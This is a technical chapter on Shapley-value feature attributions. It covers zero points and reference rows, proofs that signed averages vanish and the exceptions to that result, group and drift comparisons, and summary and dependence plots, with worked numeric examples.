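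An attribution does not predict the effect of changing a feature in the real world. Treating a patient's high blood pressure may change other features as well, and the patient's health may not change as the model's score does. Sarpong and Commey (2026) regard confusion between attributions and causal effects as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*).

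### Log odds and probabilities

Many models calculate a score and then convert it to the scale users want. Logistic regression, for example, uses a linear formula to calculate log odds (the logarithm of the odds of an event) and then converts them to a probability. The function that connects the two scales is called a link function. An analyst can explain either output, and the zero point is the mean of the one they choose.

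Converting the mean log odds to a probability does not give the mean probability. If half the background rows have log odds of 0 (a probability of 50%) and the other half have log odds of 4 (98%), the mean log odds are 2, which converts to 88%, but the mean probability is 74%. A row with log odds of 1.5 (82%) is therefore below the mean log odds but above the mean probability. If the model has only one feature, that feature's attribution for this row is negative in log odds and positive in probability.

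*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) gives an example with two independent, normally distributed features. When both features are at their means, their attributions for the log odds are zero. But if the mean log odds are positive, both attributions for the probability are positive. Learning that a feature is at its mean leaves the expected log odds unchanged but reduces their spread. Above even odds, the probability rises more slowly as the log odds increase, so a fall from the mean log odds lowers the probability more than an equal rise raises it. Reducing the spread therefore raises the expected probability.

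We can illustrate this numerically with a probit model, which resembles logistic regression but converts its score to a probability with the normal distribution. Suppose the mean score is 1 and the two features' contributions to the score have standard deviations of 2 and 1. The predicted probability is 0.841 when both features are at their means, while the mean prediction is 0.658. Kumar and Chandran's formulas attribute 0.135 of the difference to the first feature and 0.048 to the second.

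They also simulated a million rows for a logistic model with the same two standard deviations. The attributions for log odds and for probability had opposite signs in 6.45% of rows when the mean log odds were 0, and in 10.71% when they were 1. When the standard deviations were very small, the logistic curve was almost straight over the range of the data, and the disagreement nearly disappeared. Kumar and Chandran advise explaining the output that people use. A bank that estimates default rates should explain the probability, and one that only accepts or rejects applications should explain the decision.

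### Other reference points

The mean prediction is the right zero point if we want to know why a prediction differs from the average. Other comparisons need other zero points. The table applies four of them to the patient with both symptoms, who scores 90 in Model B.

| Reference | Score at the reference | Fever attribution | Cough attribution | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all patients | 25 | 30 | 35 | Why is the score above average? |
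| Mean of patients with a cough | 50 | 40 | 0 | Why is it above the average for people who cough? |
| One patient with only a fever | 0 | 0 | 90 | Why is it higher than this patient's? |
| Median of all patients | 5 | 40 | 45 | Why is it above the middle of the range of patients? |

Using a single reference row takes the least computation, since the model runs only once per subset of features. It also gives the most specific answer. But the row is hard to choose. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely offer a neutral one. A blank image can serve as a reference for image data, but data on loan applicants have no equivalent.

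One way to choose a reference row is to find one where the model's output equals the threshold at which a decision changes, such as a probability of 0.5. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) do this for neural networks in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*. Many rows usually meet this condition. For the simplest networks, they set every feature to the same percentile of its distribution, counted from the top for features with negative weights, and move the percentile until the output reaches the threshold. The attributions then explain why a case falls on one side of the threshold.

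Izzo and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on credit card defaults. As they replaced a row's features, the absolute log odds fell steadily to zero only with their reference row. This is weak evidence in its favour, because a row with a predicted probability of 0.5 has log odds of zero by definition. Their method and averaging over the data ranked features about equally well. They leave regression models to future work.

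Merrick and Taly propose choosing a comparison group. If grading software gives an essay a B+, for example, they suggest comparing it with essays that received an A− instead of with all essays. The analyst uses the same method but restricts the background data to the comparison group, whose mean prediction becomes the zero point.

Their main example is a model that predicts whether a borrower will default. The model gave a high-income applicant a score of 0.28, which led to a rejection under a rule that accepts 15% of applications. They explained the score first relative to all applications and then relative to the accepted ones.

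| Background data | Mean prediction | Credit score | Address | Income | Recently opened accounts | Debt-to-income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applications | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Recently opened accounts contribute most in both comparisons. Credit score, income and the debt ratio seem to play no part when the comparison is with all applications, but they account for about 0.07 of the 0.23 difference when it is with accepted applications. The second comparison is more useful to a rejected applicant, who wants to know what set them apart from people who got a loan.

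Ter-Minassian and colleagues object to using the mean as the zero point. They study models that predict how long patients will survive, where a few very long survival times can pull the mean well above the typical prediction. The mean may also match no actual patient, as in Model B, where nobody scores the mean of 25. Their method, median-SHAP, replaces the average in the conditional value function with a median, so the attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the median prediction. In data on 500 heart attack patients, the median prediction belonged to a 59-year-old with congestive heart failure, a BMI of 29.3 and a heart rate of 117, so a doctor can explain a prediction by comparing the patient with a real person.

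To test the method, they labelled each patient as above or below the median prediction and trained a second model to predict the label. They then compared the original model's median-SHAP and ordinary SHAP attributions with the second model's ordinary SHAP attributions. Median-SHAP came closer for three of four features in the heart data and three of four in a breast cancer dataset. The test favours the median by design, because the second model is trained to separate patients at the median, but it does show that the method does what it was built to do. Median-SHAP loses additivity across models, because the median of a sum is generally not the sum of the medians. We can therefore no longer explain the trees of an ensemble separately and add the results.

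The value of the zero point doesn't fully describe a comparison. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) explains the prediction of the model $f = -2x_1 + 1.5x_2 + 0.5x_3$ for the row $(1, 1, 1)$ against four reference distributions.

| Reference distribution | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent normal features, mean 0, variance 1 | −2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
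| The same, but with correlations of 0.5 to 0.9 (conditional version) | −0.39 | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| Independent normal features centred on the explained row, standard deviation 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A single row of zeros | −2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

The prediction for this row is 0, and so is the mean prediction under each of the four distributions. The attributions therefore sum to zero in every line, apart from small numerical errors, but they vary between lines from large effects with opposite signs to all zeros. Anyone who reports attributions should state the background data and the value function as well as the mean prediction.

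The first and last lines agree because the model is linear and the row of zeros is also the average row. They can differ in other models. In another of Herren and colleagues' functions, which contains the term $1.5|x_2|$, the attribution of $x_2$ is 0.31 measured against the independent normal distribution and 1.50 measured against the row of zeros. Here $|x_2|$ is 1, which is slightly above its average of about 0.8 but far above its minimum of 0, the value it takes in the row of zeros.

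## Why the signed average is zero, and when it is not

In the fever example, Fever's attributions for the four patients are 30, 10, −30 and −10, and Cough's are 35, −35, 15 and −15. A feature's signed average is the average of its attributions over the explained rows, with signs kept. Each feature's attributions add up to zero and the four kinds of patient are equally common, so both signed averages are zero, even though Model B uses both features.

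Efficiency means that each patient's attributions sum to the prediction minus the mean prediction. These differences average zero across patients, so the features' signed averages must sum to zero. But efficiency alone would still allow Fever to average +5 and Cough −5. To show that each feature averages zero on its own, we have to look at the value function, and its conditional and marginal versions need different arguments.

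### The conditional version

In the conditional version, the value of a coalition $S$ for row $x$ is the average prediction among rows that share the known values. Write it as $v_x(S)$ and average it over all rows:

$$E\big[v_X(S)\big] = E\big[\,E[f(X) \mid X_S]\,\big] = E[f(X)].$$

The second equality is the law of total expectation. If we split the rows into groups and average the group means, weighting each by its group's size, we get the overall mean.

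So every coalition has the same average value, whichever features it contains. Learning feature $i$ raises the expected prediction for some rows and lowers it for others, but on average it changes nothing:

$$E\big[v_X(S \cup \{i\}) - v_X(S)\big] = E[f(X)] - E[f(X)] = 0.$$

An attribution is a weighted sum of such differences, so it also averages zero. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues, 2023) gives this proof and concludes that averaging signed attributions is pointless for regression models. In the fever example, the expected scores are 45, 45, 5 and 5 when only Fever is known, and 50, 0, 50 and 0 when only Cough is known. Both sets average 25, as do the predictions.

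The proof doesn't use the Shapley weights. Even if we reveal the features in a single fixed order, each feature's contribution averages zero. The result therefore also holds for the variant that Kelen and colleagues study. That variant comes from *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) and gives more weight to some orders, such as those that reveal causes before their effects.

### The marginal version

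This argument fails for the marginal version when features are dependent. In that version, $v_x(S)$ is an average over spliced rows, whose mean prediction can differ from that of real rows. In the earlier population where the symptoms tend to occur together, 40% of patients have both, 40% have neither and 10% have each one alone. Model B's mean prediction for this population is 37. With only Fever known, the expected score is 45 for patients with a fever and 5 for the rest. With only Cough known, it is 50 for patients with a cough and 0 for the rest. The average over all patients is 25 in both cases.

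As we reveal the two symptoms, the average value goes from 37 to 25 and back to 37. Fever contributes −12 on average if we reveal it first and +12 if we reveal it second. The signed average is still zero, but only because these contributions cancel.

They cancel in every model, and the reason is a symmetry between the explained row and the baseline row. Let $\phi_i(x; b)$ be the attribution of feature $i$ when we explain row $x$ against the single baseline row $b$. As we reveal the features in some order, the model's input starts as $b$ and turns into $x$ one feature at a time. Now explain $b$ against $x$ and reveal the features in the reverse order. The input starts as $x$ and passes through the same spliced rows backwards until it reaches $b$. At feature $i$'s turn, it moves between the same two rows as before but in the opposite direction, so the change in the prediction has the opposite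 sign. The Shapley value gives an order and its reverse equal weight, and therefore

$$\phi_i(x; b) = -\phi_i(b; x).$$

We can also see this from the coalitions. Swapping the two rows gives each coalition $S$ the value that the features outside $S$ had before. If we add the original game and the swapped one, every coalition has the same value as its complement. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues prove in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) that all Shapley values of such a game are zero. By additivity, the attributions in the two games are therefore opposites. They use their result to explain why sampling each coalition together with its complement improves estimates of Shapley values.

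The table shows Fever's attribution in Model B for every pair of patients.

| Explained patient | Against both symptoms | Against fever only | Against cough only | Against neither | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms | 0 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| Fever only | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Cough only | −80 | −40 | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| Neither | −40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

A marginal attribution is the average of single-baseline attributions over the background data, so the last column repeats Fever's four attributions. Each entry above the diagonal is the negative of its mirror entry below the diagonal, and the diagonal entries are zero because a row does not differ from itself, so the whole table sums to zero.

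Dependence between the symptoms changes only how often each pair of patients occurs. A pair's weight is the product of the two patients' frequencies, so an entry and its mirror image have the same weight. In the population with correlated symptoms, Fever's marginal attributions are 24, 4, −36 and −16, and their average weighted by patient frequency is $0.4 \cdot 24 + 0.1 \cdot 4 - 0.1 \cdot 36 - 0.4 \cdot 16 = 0$.

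Unlike the conditional proof, this one needs the Shapley weights, or at least weights that are equal for an order and its reverse. If we always revealed Fever first, its marginal contributions in this population would average −12.

### Exact zeros in a finite sample

Suppose the same $m$ rows $x^1, \dots, x^m$ serve as background data and as explained rows. Then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \phi_i(x^j) = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \phi_i(x^j; x^k) = 0,$$

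because the terms for $(j,k)$ and $(k,j)$ cancel. This is exact for any number of rows. It makes no assumption about how the features are distributed or about where the rows came from, and it holds for an overfitted model as well as for a good one. It does require exact attributions. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, consider this choice of background, with every row of the data as a baseline, and call the resulting zero "uninteresting".

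The zero average has one use, as a check on software. If an analyst uses an exact marginal method to explain the same data that serve as the background, and a feature's signed average differs from zero by more than rounding error, something has gone wrong. Passing the check is only weak evidence that the attributions are correct, since many wrong attributions would also average zero.

For the conditional version, whether the signed average is exactly zero in a finite sample depends on how the analyst estimates the conditional expectations. Mase and colleagues average the predictions of rows similar to the explained one on the known features. If "similar" means identical, the rows fall into separate groups, the law of total expectation holds exactly, and the signed average is zero. If it means "within some distance", the groups overlap and the law can fail. For example, suppose a model has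 one feature, and the data has three rows with feature values 0, 1 and 2 and predictions 0, 0 and 3. If rows count as similar when their values differ by at most 1, the group means are 0, 1 and 1.5. These average 0.83, while the mean prediction is 1, so the feature's signed average is −0.17.

Estimating $v(S)$ by least-squares linear regression with an intercept avoids this problem. The fitted values always have the same mean as the predictions they were fitted to, so the signed averages over the rows used for fitting are exactly zero, even if the regression estimates the conditional expectation poorly.

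### Baselines and backgrounds that differ from the explained rows

The cancellation needs both $\phi_i(x; b)$ and $\phi_i(b; x)$ in the average. With a single baseline row, the average covers only one column of the table above. Fever's signed average over the four patients is −30 against the patient with both symptoms, −10 against the one with only a fever, 30 against the one with only a cough and 10 against the one with neither. These are the baseline patients' own attributions with the signs reversed. The same is true in any model:

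$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \phi_i(x^j; b) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \phi_i(b; x^j) = -\phi_i(b),$$

where $\phi_i(b)$ is the baseline's marginal attribution with the explained rows as background. A non-zero signed average here describes how the baseline differs from the data.

Single-baseline attributions do not in general add up to zero over the data, although Mase and colleagues state that they do. In the earlier example $f(x) = x^2$, the attribution of $x$ against the average row is $x^2$, which averages 1/3. The attributions do add up to zero for a linear model with the average row as its baseline, because their averages equal the average row's own attributions, which are all zero.

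Choosing a baseline whose prediction equals the mean prediction makes the signed averages sum to zero across the features, but the individual averages can still differ from zero. With $f = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ and both features uniform between −1 and 1, the row of zeros has a prediction of 0, which is also the mean. The signed averages against that baseline are 1/3 for $x_1$ and −1/3 for $x_2$.

A background of many rows causes the same problem if it differs systematically from the explained rows. In a linear model, the marginal attribution is $\beta_i(x_i - E[X_i])$, with the expectation taken over the background data. Its average over the explained rows is

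$$\beta_i \times (\text{mean of } x_i \text{ in the explained rows} - \text{mean of } x_i \text{ in the background data}).$$

For $f = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 4$, suppose $x_1$ averages 0 in the background data and 1/2 in the explained rows. Its signed average is +1, and it becomes −1 if the two datasets swap roles. In any model, by efficiency, the signed averages sum to the mean prediction for the explained rows minus the mean prediction for the background data. In Merrick and Taly's loan example, the mean prediction was 0.14 for all applications and 0.05 for accepted ones, so explaining all applications against the accepted ones would give signed averages that sum to 0.09.

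These averages are informative because the analyst is comparing two groups, just as averages within a subgroup of the explained rows can be. An analyst who uses training data as the background and explains newer data may get such averages without intending a comparison.

### Sampling error

A random sample of background data will not match the explained rows exactly, even if both come from the same population. Using such a sample is common because the running time grows with the size of the background. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, used 1,000 random rows as the background to explain a neural network's mortality predictions for 8,023 people. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, report that the documentation of SHAP's tree explainer recommends between 100 and 1,000 background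 rows.

We can work out how far from zero the signed average will typically be. By the sign reversal, it equals minus the average attribution of the background rows, measured against the explained rows. If the background is a random sample of $m$ of the $M$ explained rows, this is the mean of a random sample from numbers that average zero. With $s_i$ the standard deviation of feature $i$'s attributions over all $M$ rows, its typical size is about

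$$s_i \sqrt{\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{M}}.$$

This is 3% of $s_i$ for 1,000 background rows drawn from 8,023 explained rows, and would be about 10% for 100 background rows. The formula is the same for any model, and its value shrinks to zero when the background includes every explained row.

Sampling is a second source of error. When a model has many features, the software usually samples the orders in which it reveals them, so the estimated attributions average zero only in expectation, even if the background and explained rows are identical. The average is again exactly zero if the software pairs each sampled order with its reverse and uses the same orders for every row, because the sign reversal works for each pair.

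### A different output for each row

Both proofs assume that the analyst explains the same function $f$ for every row. With classifiers, analysts sometimes explain the probability of each row's own true label instead. Suppose half the rows belong to each of two classes and the model is always right and fully confident. The probability of the true label is then 1 for every row, and its expected value with no features known is 1/2. Each row's attributions sum to +1/2, so the average attribution can't be zero for every feature.

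*Asymmetric Shapley values* averages attributions of this kind. The averages sum to the model's accuracy (more precisely, the average probability it gives the true label) minus a baseline that depends on how common the classes are. If the attributions in this example instead explained the probability of one fixed class, they would sum to +1/2 for half the rows and −1/2 for the other half, and the signed averages would be zero again.

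### The tree rule

The last exception concerns the tree rule, which handles unknown features using the training counts stored in the tree. It can occur even with default software settings and unlimited data. Filom and colleagues note that the rule agrees with the marginal version if the features are independent, so the signed averages over the training rows are zero in that case. Neither proof applies if the features are dependent.

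Consider $f = x_1 x_2$, where both features are 0 or 1. In 40% of rows both are 1, in 40% both are 0, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. The tree splits on $x_1$ first and, if $x_1 = 1$, on $x_2$. The mean prediction is 0.4. The tree rule gives these attributions:

| Row $(x_1, x_2)$ | Share of rows | Value, only $x_1$ known | Value, only $x_2$ known | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
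|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.45 | 0.05 |
| (0, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Weighted average | | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.075 | −0.075 |

The signed averages are 0.075 and −0.075. For comparison, the attributions of $x_1$ average 0.325 in absolute value, so the discrepancy is not negligible.

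The last line also shows where it comes from. In the conditional version, both single-feature values would average 0.4, and in the marginal version both would average 0.25. The tree rule gives 0.4 for one and 0.25 for the other. As with Model B, it takes account of the dependence when only the feature at the root is known, and assumes independence when only the other one is. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls this hidden assumption of independence the path dependency problem. The signed averages follow directly:

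$$\bar\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.4 - 0.4) + \tfrac12(0.4 - 0.25) = 0.075, \qquad \bar\phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.25 - 0.4) + \tfrac12(0.4 - 0.4) = -0.075.$$

If the tree split on $x_2$ first, the two results would swap, although every prediction would stay the same. Model A is this function multiplied by 80. Under the same correlation, its signed averages are +6 points for Fever, which it splits on first, and −6 for Cough. Model B splits on Cough first, so Cough gets +6 and Fever −6. Model B's extra 10 points for a cough do not change these averages, because the rule makes no error on a tree with only one feature.

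Filom and colleagues constructed two trees that compute the same function, with predictions of 1, 2 and 2.03, but split first on different features. The two first splits are almost equally good by the usual criteria, so training could produce either tree. Yet the tree rule ranks the two features differently in the two trees for 27% of the data. From their figures, the signed average in each tree is about 0.063 for the feature at the root and −0.063 for the other, so each feature's sign depends on which tree the algorithm produces. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives a similar example in which an individual attribution, not just an average, changes sign between two trees with identical predictions.

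In an ensemble, each feature's signed average is the sum of its signed averages in the individual trees, which may partly cancel or accumulate. A reader could easily mistake a positive average for evidence that the feature tends to raise predictions. Using the explained rows as background data makes each feature's signed average zero.

### Reading a zero

The signed average is zero because we measure attributions against the mean of the same data. This holds for every feature, so we can't use the signed average to determine whether the model uses a feature or which way the feature moves predictions. In a linear model, the attributions $\beta_i(x_i - E[X_i])$ average to zero whether $\beta_i$ is 1,000, −1,000 or 0.

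*φ-Table* (2025) uses a model in which two features affect predictions differently but both have a signed average of zero. Let $f = a(x_1^2 - 1) + c x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and $x_1$ is distributed symmetrically around 0. Each feature's attribution is its term in the sum. The second feature has a clear direction, given by the sign of $c$. The first has no overall direction, because predictions rise as $x_1$ moves away from zero on either side, but with a large enough $a$ it moves predictions more than the second does. A third feature that the model ignored would also have a signed average of zero.

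To tell whether a feature matters, we have to look at how its attributions vary from row to row. *InstaSHAP* (2025) suggests checking whether their variance is greater than zero. Practitioners more often take absolute values before averaging, which also prevents positive and negative attributions from cancelling.

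## How to report the direction of a feature's influence

Averaging absolute values discards the direction of a feature's influence. In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's model $f = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 4$, with both features uniform between −1 and 1, the attributions are $2x_1$ and $-3x_2$. Their absolute values average 1 and 1.5. If we replaced the −3 with 3, larger values of $x_2$ would raise predictions instead of lowering them, but both averages would stay the same.

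We can recover the direction of a feature's influence by averaging its signed attributions over part of the data or by comparing each attribution with the feature's value in the same row.

### Signed averages over a subgroup

If we explain only a subgroup but keep the full data as background, the signed averages no longer have to be zero. They add up to the subgroup's mean prediction minus the overall mean. The table applies this to Model B, whose overall mean is 25.

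| Subgroup | Mean prediction | Gap | Fever signed average | Cough signed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a cough | 50 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Patients without a cough | 0 | −25 | 0 | −25 |
| Patients with a fever | 45 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Patients without a fever | 5 | −20 | −20 | 0 |

Both symptoms raise the score. Among patients with a cough, Fever's attribution is 30 for those with a fever and −30 for those without. These values average to zero because half of these patients have a fever, the same share as in the whole population. In the population where the symptoms tend to occur together, 80% of patients with a cough also have a fever. The mean prediction for all patients with a cough is then 74, 37 points above the overall mean. In the marginal version, Fever accounts for 12 of those points and Cough for 25.

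If the background contains only the patients with a cough, each feature's Shapley values again average zero across those patients. In the original population, Fever then gets 40 for the patient with both symptoms and −40 for the one with only a cough, while Cough gets 0 for both.

### Comparing groups

Subtracting one group's average signed Shapley values from another's shows how much each feature contributes to the gap between their mean predictions. In the original population, patients with a cough score 50 points more on average than patients without one, and Cough accounts for all 50. The choice of background data can change how the gap is divided among the features, but not its size. If the background data consists only of a patient with neither symptom, Fever gets 20 of the 50 points and Cough gets 30, although fever is equally common in both groups.

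SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* uses this method on 10,000 simulated loan applicants whose true risk of default does not depend on sex. A model predicts default from job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. When the simulation under-reports women's income, their average predicted risk rises above men's, and the attributions show that reported income is responsible. Each tree splits only once, so the features don't interact and the choice of background doesn't affect how this difference is divided among them.

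An auditor who finds the feature responsible for a gap still needs evidence from outside the model to judge whether the gap is justified. Here we know that women's true incomes are the same as men's, so the gap comes from a measurement error. But reported income would account for the gap in the same way if women really earned less.

The lack of a gap between groups can also be misleading. In another simulation, under-reported job histories raise women's predicted risk, while under-reported defaults in the training data lower it through a shopping score correlated with sex. The average predictions for men and women don't measurably differ, but the signed average Shapley values show the two opposite effects.

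Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, construct a case where the predictions have the same distribution in two groups. The model is $f = x_1 + x_2$. In one group $x_1$ averages 2 and $x_2$ averages −2, and in the other group the averages are reversed. With the full data as background, the signed average attributions for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 2 and −2 in the first group and −2 and 2 in the second. To detect such cases, Mougan and colleagues train a classifier to guess a person's group from the attributions. If it does better than chance, they conclude that the model violates equal treatment.

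Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further, claiming that this "proves that the model is treating groups differently". I think this is too strong. The model in the example adds the same two numbers for everyone, and the attributions differ only because the groups have different feature values. The difference may be a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove discrimination.

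It can also matter whether a feature helps both groups or only one. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, consider a feature that raises acceptance rates for both men and women, but more for men. Reducing its role narrows the gap but lowers both groups' acceptance rates. If a feature helps men and harms women, reducing its role narrows the gap and benefits women. Signed averages can't distinguish these cases when the two groups make up all the background data. A feature's two averages, weighted by group size, must then sum to zero, so if one is positive the other is negative.

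### Detecting drift

Analysts also compare attributions over time to detect drift, a change in the data that a model receives after training. If we explain recent rows against a background of past rows, the features' signed averages sum to the change in the mean prediction. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses changes in attributions to diagnose the causes of drift in supply-chain forecasts.

The values of a model's features can change a lot without making the model much less accurate. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* studies a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. During the first wave of COVID-19, fewer patients walked in, fewer had wounds and more had viral complaints. Yet the probability that the model ranked a random admitted patient above a random patient who went home fell only slightly, from 0.856 to 0.83.

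A signed average can miss drift if a feature's values spread out equally in both directions, because the positive and negative changes cancel. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) instead compares the full distributions of attributions by testing whether a classifier can distinguish old rows from new ones.

### Gaps in predictions and gaps in outcomes

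In all these comparisons, the model is the same for both groups or periods, so only differences in the features can produce a gap in its predictions. Real outcomes can also differ because the same features lead to different results in each group or period. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) give the example of two hospitals whose death rates may differ because their patients differ or because their care does. They point out that Shapley values explain variation within one population and are not designed to separate these two causes.

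Koh (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*, separates them by using a different model for each group. Let $f_A$ and $f_B$ give the expected outcomes in groups $A$ and $B$, let $\bar f$ be the average of the two models, and let $d = f_A - f_B$. The gap in mean outcomes is then

$$\underbrace{E_A[\bar f(X)] - E_B[\bar f(X)]}_{\text{different features}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12 E_A[d(X)] + \tfrac12 E_B[d(X)]}_{\text{different outcomes for the same features}}.$$

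If both groups use the same model, $d$ is zero and the second part disappears. For the same reason, attributions from a fixed model can't show that the relationship between features and outcomes has changed over time.

Even the first part can be hard to interpret. In one set of intensive-care patients, Quintero and colleagues found that men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. Differences in measurements at admission accounted for +2.1 points of this gap under a linear model fitted to women, but −0.7 under one fitted to men, although the second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Neither figure is a causal effect. Koh's formula would average the two figures to +0.7. Quintero and colleagues object that averaging hides the disagreement and recommend reporting both.

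### Summary and dependence plots

Unlike subgroup averages, plots of individual attributions don't require us to choose groups. Lundberg and colleagues introduced two such plots that have become standard. One of them, the SHAP summary plot, has one line per feature, ordered by mean absolute attribution. Each row of data contributes one dot to each line. The dot's horizontal position shows the attribution, and its colour shows whether the feature's value is low (blue) or high (red). If the red dots lie to the right and the blue dots to the left, larger values of the feature go with higher predictions.

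One summary plot, for a model of the risk of death, showed patterns that a single importance score for each feature would have hidden. The model was trained on 9,932 people whom researchers had followed for up to 20 years. Age was the most important feature, and its dots changed smoothly from blue to red as the attributions increased. Systolic blood pressure had a large effect only for a minority of people with high values. For many features, the dots extended far to the right but not to the left, so extreme values could raise the predicted risk a lot but not lower it much.

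A dependence plot shows each row as a dot, with one feature's value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis. With marginal Shapley values, if the feature doesn't interact with others, all rows with the same value have the same attribution and the dots form a curve. Interactions spread the dots vertically. In the mortality model, people with the same high blood pressure had different attributions for it, and colouring the dots by age showed that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people.

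For Fever in Model B, the plot has dots at 30 and 10 for patients with a fever, and at −10 and −30 for those without. Lundberg and colleagues also define SHAP interaction values, which separate a feature's own effect from its interactions. With two features, each gets half of

$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

For the patient with both symptoms, the interaction is $90 - 45 - 50 + 25 = 20$. Half of it goes to Fever, so 10 of Fever's 30 points come from the interaction and 20 from its main effect. For the patient with only a fever, the interaction contributes −10 and the main effect is again 20. Fever's main effect is −20 for both patients without a fever, so a plot of the main effects has no vertical spread at either value of Fever.

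### Slope and correlation

Plots take up space, and a model may have hundreds of features. To summarise direction in a number, we can fit a straight line to the dependence plot and report its slope, or report the correlation between the feature's values and its attributions:

$$b_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, \phi_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_i)}, \qquad r_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, \phi_i)}{\mathrm{SD}(x_i)\,\mathrm{SD}(\phi_i)}.$$

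The slope is the average change in the attribution per unit of the feature. The correlation measures how closely the dots follow a straight line, however steep the line is. If 1 means a symptom is present and 0 means it is absent, the slopes in Model B are 40 for Fever and 50 for Cough, and the correlations are 0.89 and 0.93.

In a linear model, the marginal version's attributions for a feature have a slope equal to its coefficient and, unless the coefficient is zero, a correlation of 1 or −1 with the feature's values. A coefficient of 0.001 therefore gives the same correlation as one of 1,000. In the conditional version, the slope also depends on the other features. In the earlier example $f = x_1$, where the features have a correlation of 0.8, the unused feature $x_2$ has a slope of 0.4 and a correlation of 1 with its attributions. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026)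 also finds that conditional slopes change as features become more correlated.

*An Interpretable Linguistically-Grounded Analysis of Scene Saliency in Movie Screenplays* (2026) treats correlations above 0.85 in absolute value as signs of a strong linear relationship, and reports 0.93 for the depth of a scene's discourse structure. But a relationship with a high correlation can still be curved. For $f = x^3$ with $x$ uniform between −1 and 1, the correlation is 0.92, although the curve is almost flat in the middle and steep at the ends.

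Reporting magnitude and slope separately can reveal features that an importance ranking would miss. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) do this in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, a study of reward models, which score chatbot responses and help to train chatbots. They measured how reliably reward models picked the response in a pair that a user had preferred, then trained a small neural network to predict this reliability from differences between the two responses. The table gives some of their results for pairs that the reward models had seen in training.

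| Difference between preferred and rejected response | Mean absolute attribution | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's rating | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| Length in tokens (words or parts of words) | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Share of distinct words | 0.02 | −0.99 | −0.26 |
| Violation of a moderation policy | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.21 |

The moderation feature differed between the two responses in only 0.57% of pairs, so its mean absolute attribution rounds to zero, but its slope shows that it matters when it does differ. Verhoeven and colleagues consider the mean absolute value unsuitable for such rare features. Slopes depend on the units and spread of each feature, so they don't rank features fairly either.

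The paper's formula for the slope uses the network's prediction where the feature's value should be, but its text describes the usual regression slope, and the numbers fit that description. The attributions are only indirect evidence about the reward models, because they explain the small network, which accounted for 56% of the variance in the reward models' performance on these pairs.

### Effects with no single direction

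A slope can be zero even if the feature completely determines the prediction. Let $f = x^2$, with $x$ distributed symmetrically around 0. The attribution is $x^2 - E[x^2]$, and its covariance with $x$ is

$$E\big[x(x^2 - E[x^2])\big] = E[x^3] - E[x]\,E[x^2] = 0.$$

The slope and the correlation are both zero because predictions fall as $x$ rises towards 0 and then rise again. If $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1, the slope is −1 among negative values and +1 among positive ones. The dependence plot shows the whole U shape. Subgroup averages also reveal this pattern if we choose the right groups. The signed average is 0 among positive values of $x$ and 0 among negative values, but it is +0.25 among values more than 1/2 away from zero and −0.25 among the rest.

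*φ-Table* tests how often important features lack a clear direction. It ranks features by mean absolute attribution, then fits a linear regression of the model's predictions on the top features and reports the coefficients with confidence intervals. In simulations with two linear features and several others that were U-shaped, interacting, redundant or irrelevant, about 56% of the top-ranked features had no clear direction, though that figure largely reflects the simulation's design. On seven real datasets, the share of top features whose confidence interval excluded zero ranged from 64% for bicycle rentals to 100% for two others.

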